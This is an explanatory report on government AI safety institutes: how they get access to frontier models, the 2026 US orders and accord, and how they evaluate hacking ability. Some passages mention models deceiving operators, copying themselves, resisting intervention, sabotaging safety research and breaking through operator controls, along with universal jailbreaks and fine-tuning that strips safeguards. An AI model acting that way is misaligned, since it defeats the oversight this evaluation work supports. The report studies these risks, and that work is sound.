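# Government AI safety institutes as sources of evidence for AI governance: evaluations, audits and monitoring

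## What are government AI safety institutes for?

A government AI safety institute is a public body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and reports what it finds. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up bodies like the British one. Most of these institutes have no legal power over companies. They cannot block a release or impose a fine, and most cannot demand a model to test. They can offer only information, so the case for them depends on whether governments lack it.

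### The gap between companies and the state

A company that trains a large AI model learns much about it before anyone else does. Its staff watch the model throughout training. They can test it with and without its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop it from helping with harmful acts. After release, they can read records of how people use it. Officials see the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish.

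When the British government founded its institute, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, according to its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and most of that work went on inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify the results. The paper also says that companies had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and that competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they told one another.

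Companies could narrow the gap by publishing more, but the UK government gave two reasons why this would not be enough. First, developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, which makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's. Second, some tests need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which details an attacker is missing, and governments guard that knowledge closely. Three years later, the British minister for AI told Parliament that the state "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

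The speed of AI development makes the gap worse. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recounts that the European Union began designing its AI institutions in 2021 and opened its AI Office in early 2024. ChatGPT was released in between. Guidance is quicker to write than a statute, but perhaps still too slow to keep up with new models. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the successor, GLM-5.3, 59 days later, on 14 August. In November, NIST published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much a model adds to what people can do without it. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), gave the public 90 days to comment. At that pace, a developer can replace its model while officials are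 still collecting comments on how to test the old one.

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, based a proposal on this mismatch two years before any institute existed. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they argued that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. They expected this to help in ordinary times, because officials who know what AI can do can better steer it towards useful ends. They also expected it to give early warning of new capabilities with strategic consequences and of harmful systems already in use.

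This proposal is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Even someone who expects little harm should want good measurements, if only to prevent unnecessary rules. In practice, though, a government can follow published research and public benchmarks without anyone's permission, but it needs permission to test unreleased models, which are the ones it knows least about.

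### What a test, an audit and monitoring would each reveal

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo et al.), along with narrower systems that could do comparable harm. American intelligence officials similarly define a frontier model as one near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks (quoted in House Republican Policy Committee, 2026).

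Under a relative definition, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer counts as a frontier model, even though it can still do everything it could do then. In June 2026 President Trump took a different approach to one kind of risk. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies are to choose a threshold of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A fixed threshold does not shift as newer models improve. However, the benchmarking is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies or whether it makes sense.

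To see what the institutes' methods can establish, imagine a company a month away from releasing a frontier model called Heron. The company has published a safety policy in which it promises to test the finished model for hacking ability, block requests for help with cyberattacks, and review suspicious accounts within a day.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards restrain it. Suppose an institute tests Heron in ten cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Heron breaks into seven with its safeguards off, but with them on it refuses most of the time and breaks into one. The institute might also give Heron a long task to do unsupervised and check whether it works around its instructions. This is pre-deployment testing because the company has not yet released the model, so there is still time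 to fix what the testers find. The score of seven depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, more tools or more computing time, so another week of work might have raised it to nine.

The evaluation doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. An audit could, because it is an independent check of a company's claims, procedures and records against a stated standard, which here is the company's own policy. The auditor asks for the test logs and discovers that the company ran its hacking tests six weeks ago, on a version of Heron that has since been trained further. The auditor also learns from interviews that two engineers can switch off the filters without anyone's approval. More testing on cyber ranges would not have revealed either fact.

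Monitoring is the ongoing collection of evidence about models in use, including incidents and patterns of use. Three months after Heron's release, the company's records show several hundred accounts that split an attack into small, innocent-looking requests, none of which triggers the filters. Nobody had thought to test for this. Monitoring works only where use leaves a record that someone can read, which depends on how the company releases the model. If it had released Heron as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, people would be running copies on their own machines, and the company would have no such records and no way to recall the model.

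A good result from one of these methods is therefore only weak evidence that the others would give good results too. Heron could show little hacking ability in every cyber range, and the company that owns it could still have sloppy controls. Governments nonetheless built their institutes mainly around evaluation, which Araujo and colleagues describe as central to everything the early institutes did.

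### The British institute and the aim to "minimise surprise"

According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government accordingly gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced faster than expected or in an unforeseen direction.

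Preventing surprises is an odd goal for a public body, because prevented surprises can't be counted, unlike the deaths, accidents or fraud that most safety agencies exist to reduce. But the goal fits a body that produces only knowledge, and the government acknowledged the limits of that knowledge. It wrote that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities and might fail to establish that safeguards work. It also said that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model, and that it was "not a regulator".

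The founding paper set out four areas for the early tests:

- abilities that help people do harm, such as hacking, work with biological or chemical agents, and large-scale disinformation
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and psychological harm, which the institute might study partly after release through usage data and incident reports
- the strength of safeguards, including whether an attacker could break them or steal the model's parameters
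- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself, resisting attempts to intervene or helping to build more powerful systems

The government has since narrowed this list. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI under both names) and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which removed much of the work on society. AISI has still grown, and Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that it had more than 100 technical specialists. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it relies on the companies' goodwill.

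### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo, Fort and Guest wrote their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about a year after the first institutes appeared. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and found that all three were government bodies with technical staff and no regulatory powers. Their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI rather than every use of AI in the country.

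Araujo and colleagues think the narrow mandate makes sense because health and financial agencies already know how to handle the problems AI raises in hospitals or banks, whereas the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up with them. They also think that an institute's technical focus and state backing together help it draw other governments into talks.

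They sort the work into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation is part of all three. The research is mostly empirical and includes developing better tests and studying how to make models safer. Cooperation means connecting government, industry and other countries, for instance through the International Network, a group of national institutes launched in November 2024. It also includes building scientific consensus. The UK institute, for example, took on the secretariat for an international report on the state of AI safety science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

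An institute without legal powers can use standards to try to change what companies do. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break through the operator's controls. The ninth practice is "Notify Government". All ten are voluntary, so a company that doesn't report an incident breaks no rule in the document.

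The institutes shared a common design but differed in scale and emphasis. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British government named evaluation, research and information exchange as its institute's core functions. The American institute was part of a standards agency and spent more of its effort on guidelines.

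Araujo and colleagues also report three complaints from analysts. Some thought the institutes were too specialised, because they neglected either innovation and competitiveness or fairness and bias. Others thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. The third complaint, which matters most for the value of the institutes' evidence, was that working closely with companies was productive but might make the institutes less impartial. It is hard to see how an institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate could avoid this problem, because it needs their continued consent and also has to publish findings about them.

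### Three names for the American institute

The US body opened as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would stay inside the agency. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that the new name marks a turn away from the word "safety", but that the main role looks more or less the same. According to the article, the centre would still test models, make voluntary agreements with developers and act as industry's main contact in government.

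The current name dates from autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their websites, reports and other non-statutory material. NIST announced that it was updating its communications to match, and by mid-October it was publishing under the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Given the timing, the order is probably the reason for the new name.

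The term "superintelligence" (SI) can mislead, because researchers usually use it for a machine far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The order's definition is broader and probably includes spam filters. It covers whatever federal law already counted as AI, namely any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set.

CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and NIST wants it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign adversaries' systems and compares American systems with rival ones. The same list of duties includes work more typical of a trade negotiator, such as defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"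 by foreign governments and working for US dominance of international standards. In March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas, including spreading AI through the US economy, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. Testing for dangerous capabilities was not on the list, though the centre was still doing it.

None of this shows that CAISI has ever distorted a result, but readers should consider who ran the evaluation, especially when it compares a Chinese model with an American one.

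### The institutes by country

Governments elsewhere have copied the model loosely. Araujo and colleagues expected a second wave of institutes that would focus on innovation as well as safety, perhaps starting with France. They doubted that China had a real equivalent, because the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024 had weak links to the state and little public output. Chinese institutions launched a successor of sorts in February 2025, also as a network. Several of these bodies are new, and governments readily rename and move them, so the last column dates each entry. Entries from 2024 or 2025 may be out of date.

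| Country | Institute and host body | Legal powers over developers | Main output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, founded under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None to compel access to models | Evaluations of frontier models; testing tools | November 2026 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri) |
| United States | CAISSI, within NIST | None; voluntary agreements with developers | Unclassified evaluations; voluntary guidance | November 2026 (NIST) |
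| Japan | AI Safety Institute, under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None | Evaluations; work on standards | October 2024 (Araujo and colleagues) |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | Evaluations and research | November 2024, at launch |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | None | Research | October 2024 (Araujo and colleagues) |
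| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, within the federal innovation ministry | None | Research and evaluations | November 2024, at launch |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None; advises government and regulators | Testing and advice | November 2025, at announcement |
| France | INESIA, a network of existing public bodies under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | None of its own | Evaluations and research | Early 2025, at launch |
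| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners under the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | None | Research by the partners | January 2025, at announcement |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state-backed institutes | None | Exchanges with foreign institutes and experts | February 2025, at launch |

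## How do the institutes get access to models?

An institute that can't force a developer to hand over a model has to ask, and what it can find out depends heavily on what the developer agrees to show. Some testers get little more access than a customer, while others can examine the model's parameters and question the engineers who trained it.

### From the public product to the weights

Suppose an institute wants to test Heron, the imaginary frontier model. The shallowest access is the product that anyone can buy. The institute can use it to find out what an ordinary customer could get Heron to do, but only after release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product's filters also hide how capable the underlying model is. Limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few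 runs for a statistically meaningful result.

If the company supplies an early version through a programming interface, the institute can run the same tests before release and assess whether Heron is fit to go out as it is. But when this version refuses to help with an attack, the testers don't know whether it is capable of helping. To find out, they need a version with reduced safeguards. The company can provide a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Without this access, nobody outside the company could have learned that Heron breaks into seven cyber ranges with its safeguards off and one with them on.

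Like many current models, Heron writes out its reasoning before it answers, and customers may see only part of that text. For the three ranges where Heron failed even without safeguards, the full text helps testers tell whether it lacked the skill, refused partway through or did worse than it could have. The reasoning may also contain plans that never appear in the final answer.

An institute can learn about the company's work, as well as the model, from internal documents and conversations with staff. If it knows which tests the company has run and how they turned out, it can spend its time on whatever the company neglected. It can also ask whether the version it received is the one customers will get.

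The deepest access is to the weights (the model's parameters). With the weights, testers can study what happens inside Heron as it works. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, to find out how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. A company might also offer something in between, such as access to the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, which makes test results less noisy. CAISI didn't need permission to assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because it is an open-weight model, but it had to wait for the release.

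The length of an institute's access to a model matters as well as its depth. Charnock and colleagues found that some outside evaluators get more than 20 working days with a model and others get none before release. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute with five days of deep access may well learn less than one with a month of ordinary API access, because testers need time to fix broken tests and run them again.

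Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes. For a minor update, being able to prompt the model and having basic information about it might be enough. For a large jump in ability, they would add substantial technical information and some access to the model's internals. They would give full access to the weights when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

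### The case against testing from the outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) objected in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* to how outsiders were then testing the leading models. As far as the public knew, companies gave auditors little more than black-box access, which let them send prompts and read the answers. White-box access would also have included the weights.

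Casper and colleagues' most important argument is that good test results can't prove a model is free of a flaw, even though one bad answer can reveal it, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Looking inside the model can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In their example, an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If the auditor can only prompt the model, they can only collect examples in which it doesn't seem to pander. Access to the internals lets them check whether the model represents the conservative or liberal views a user has revealed, since it can hardly adjust its answers to those views if it doesn't.

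They also warned that a developer who knows the tests can change how the model behaves on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

The argument about clean results still holds, but it is less clear that access to the weights would have solved the problem in 2024. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect and nobody yet knew how to apply the most thorough ones to large models. Fine-tuning was a stronger reason to want deep access, because researchers had already shown that training on a few harmful examples could undo most of a model's safety training.

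Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that every audit should have at least black-box access. Testers who query the real system can see how it would behave in practice, and their methods work regardless of what is inside it. This is compatible with the earlier paper, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. It is still unclear when the benefits of deeper access outweigh its drawbacks.

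Giving evaluators access is risky for companies. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or take what they learn at one company to a competitor, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Casper and colleagues thought that companies could manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting auditors run tests remotely. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. They compared this to nuclear oversight, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities.

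By 2026 the institutes had more access to models than auditors had in 2024, though much less than Casper and colleagues wanted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often still get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and cites tests by CAISI and AISI as examples of deeper access. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that AISI similarly switched off important cyber classifiers in July 2026 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

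Access to a model without safeguards lets the institutes estimate how much harm the model could help someone do, which is what they most want to know. But the model is still a black box if testers can only prompt it, and the objection about clean results still applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals, training data and companies' own test results as "highly limited".

### The American and British agreements

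CAISI's first two voluntary agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024 and promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

CAISI partly closed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, which may be necessary for tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons. Evaluators from other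 agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that voluntary agreements can produce real access. But NIST's announcement doesn't say how those evaluations were divided among companies, how long each lasted or how many important models CAISI never saw.

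The British institute, AISI, had more trouble getting access at first. Research Professional News reported that a House of Commons committee praised its "impressive and growing" team in May 2024 but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models. AISI has since tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without any new power to demand access. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed agreements with AISI and CAISI on the same day, and the one with AISI was broader.

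### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a second route to unreleased models. The White House gave the main role to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, with the NSA and CISA acting for the last two. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only tells the three departments to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The process has four steps:

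1. The departments build the classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on crosses the threshold.
3. If the model does cross it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

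The order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models, so a company can skip every step that involves it and still release its model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer five. The period also ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Earlier drafts reportedly had a 90-day window, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

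The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was very good at helping to design pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

WSGR Data Advisor warns that even developers may learn little about how the government judged their models and will have limited means to challenge a decision. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This division of labour seems reasonable because the centres already have secure facilities and would not depend on money from developers.

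### The framework that nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary part of the process. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

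Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though one source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. The government reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies will review them. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, both American ones and the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

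Both supporters and critics of stricter AI regulation objected to the White House keeping its model evaluation framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" emerging. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only companies know what is in it.

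There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and some questions might describe real methods of attack. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing which kinds of model are eligible or how long a review lasts.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The accord creates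 no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

The external evaluator could be an institute or a private firm, and Mascellino describes no requirement for companies to show the government anything. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six signatories.

A few days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and Clayton. None comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the American institute.

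The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

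The government may let industry set many of the standards. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the NSA's former chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen predicts that Clayton will let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen argues that nobody will trust these companies if they alone define safety, and suggests that a national laboratory help decide what to measure.

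The US institute, now CAISI, keeps its agreements with developers, its unclassified evaluations and its voluntary guidance. These could matter most for biological and chemical risks, which the NSA's hacking benchmark doesn't cover. But the institute is in a weak position to defend its role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned within months. Two former officials said that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

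### Is voluntary access enough?

Companies have good reasons to cooperate. A respected evaluation makes their safety claims more believable and can reveal problems they would rather fix before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, add that a company that stays out of the June framework may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Some companies want the institutes to be stronger. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support.

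It is harder to say how voluntary this cooperation is. Forlini writes that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. The following month, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model. OpenAI had been sharing models since 2024 and might have done the same without pressure. But developers now know that the government can take a model off the market, so their recent cooperation is poor evidence of what they would do if they were entirely free to refuse.

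Even a cooperative company controls which version of a model an institute tests, when, and for how long. AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reported preference for nearly finished models means that the results will describe something close to what customers get. But it leaves little time for repairs, and it lets a company use a powerful model internally for months before any official sees it. Nolan notes that one of OpenAI's unreleased models was involved in a hacking incident that summer.

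The most serious weakness of voluntary access is that a company can refuse it. More than 40 completed evaluations show that many developers agree, but a developer that is in a hurry or has something to hide gives governments the most reason to worry and is also the likeliest to refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part, and Levi and colleagues note that the June order contains no penalty for staying out.

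## How does an institute evaluate a model?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI tested how well it could hack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before. What a government can learn from the result depends on AISI's choices, starting with the kind of test it ran.

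### Four kinds of test

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells testers to decide why they are running an evaluation before they build anything, because the purpose shapes every later decision.

The Mythos Preview evaluation was a capability test. AISI's staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result is not evidence of whether it would attack unprompted.

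To test a model's tendency to misbehave, which researchers usually call its propensity, an institute puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and counts how often it does. AISI, for instance, has published an update on its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

In a safeguard test, the testers try to defeat a model's defences as an attacker would. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks" even against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that defeat a model's defences across many different requests. The same set of tasks can test both capabilities and safeguards, as Heron's scores with and without safeguards showed.

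The fourth kind is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. It is the slowest and most expensive of the four, and it comes closest to what a government wants to know about misuse.

### From a harm to a task

The concern that criminals might use AI to break into companies is too vague to test, so testers have to work out which abilities a break-in requires and then find tasks that need them. AISI does this for hacking at two levels.

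The lower level consists of capture-the-flag challenges. Each hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model can reach it only by finding and exploiting a weakness. These tasks are easy to score, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

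Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model that is good at each step separately might still fail to complete the whole attack, and the individual challenges would not reveal that.

The International Network's guide distinguishes two ways a task can mislead. A task lacks construct validity if it fails to measure the ability it is meant to measure. Even if it measures that ability well, it lacks external validity if the test conditions differ too much from real ones. The Last Ones seems to have strong construct validity but weaker external validity. AISI points out that its ranges have no active defenders and lack security tools that real networks often have. The model is also not penalized for actions that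 would set off an alarm.

Evaluators also need something to compare a score with. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It grades its shorter tasks by the experience they require. Apprentice tasks are for people with less than a year in the field, while expert tasks typically require ten years or more. These human baselines make results much easier to explain to officials, but they are rough. The 20-hour figure, for example, is an estimate, and people vary a lot in how long they take.

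### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the elicitation was poor. To rule out poor elicitation, testers rewrite the instructions, adjust the settings, look at what went wrong and try again.

If testers keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the score will partly reflect their adjustments, and the model will do worse on new questions. To avoid this, the International Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, a tester might use five to explore how the model behaves, 75 to tune the prompts, and the last 20, held back until the setup is final, to produce the reported score. The Network describes tuning and scoring on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Splitting the questions is easy with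 a long list of short ones, but doing the same with cyber ranges is much harder, because AISI had only two.

The setting that has turned out to matter most for hacking tests is the computing budget. Testers usually express it in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A model with a larger budget can plan for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular had already reported, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) put numbers on the effect across several fields:

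- In AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Some needed 50 million.
- On public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent. On mathematics and academic questions the gain was about 22 per cent.
- No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens.

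The most striking result about Mythos Preview, that it took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, depended on how many tokens AISI was willing to pay for. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. If it had stopped at 10 million, the model would have failed all ten attempts, and a minister might have read that AI could not yet take over such a network. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so three in ten is probably an underestimate of what the model could do with more.

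Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones that worry governments.

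AISI also measured how the token budget affects a model's "80 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

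This doesn't mean testers should always use as much computing power as they can. Extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and on a benchmark of health questions every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A petty criminal would also use less computing power than a foreign intelligence service. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen 2026) recommends reporting ability as a function of computing power and comparing generations of models at equal budgets. That seems right, since an official could then look up a model's ability at the budget that matches the attacker they have in mind. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative result.

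### Running the test and reading the transcripts

Before the full test, a careful institute does a few small runs to check that the software works. It also checks that the model is set up properly. The company or cloud service running the model may have configured it badly or compressed it to save money, and a tester who doesn't notice will measure a worse model than the one people will use. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

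It also recommends preregistration, in which the team writes down its experiments, drafts its report, and gets both approved before it has access to the model. This has a practical benefit as well as a scientific one. An institute may get a model for only a few days, and preregistration means the team doesn't spend them arguing about what to test.

AISI runs evaluations with Inspect, software it developed and made freely available in April 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, records what happens and scores the results. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Singapore has a comparable tool called Moonshot.

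Shared software matters because small details of the code can change a score. Suppose the British and Australian institutes test the same model with their own programs and get 60 and 45 per cent. The gap could come from how the programs handle a lost connection or how strictly they grade answers. If both institutes use the same program, they can rule out most such explanations and rerun each other's tests. A new institute can also start testing without hiring a team to write the software. But if the shared program has a bug, every institute that uses it will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong result look more certain.

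After the runs, the institute scores them. Software can automatically check whether the model captured the flag in a hacking test, but testers often use a second AI model to grade written answers against a detailed marking scheme. The International Network advises comparing a sample of the second model's marks with human marks.

Even when each run has a clear outcome, the testers have to choose how to combine the results. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, an average success rate of 30 per cent. Its score is 100 per cent if one success is enough to count the task as solved, and zero if most attempts must succeed. All three measures are legitimate. The average describes a typical attempt, the one-success rule suits an attacker who can keep trying, and the majority rule suits a customer who needs a dependable product.

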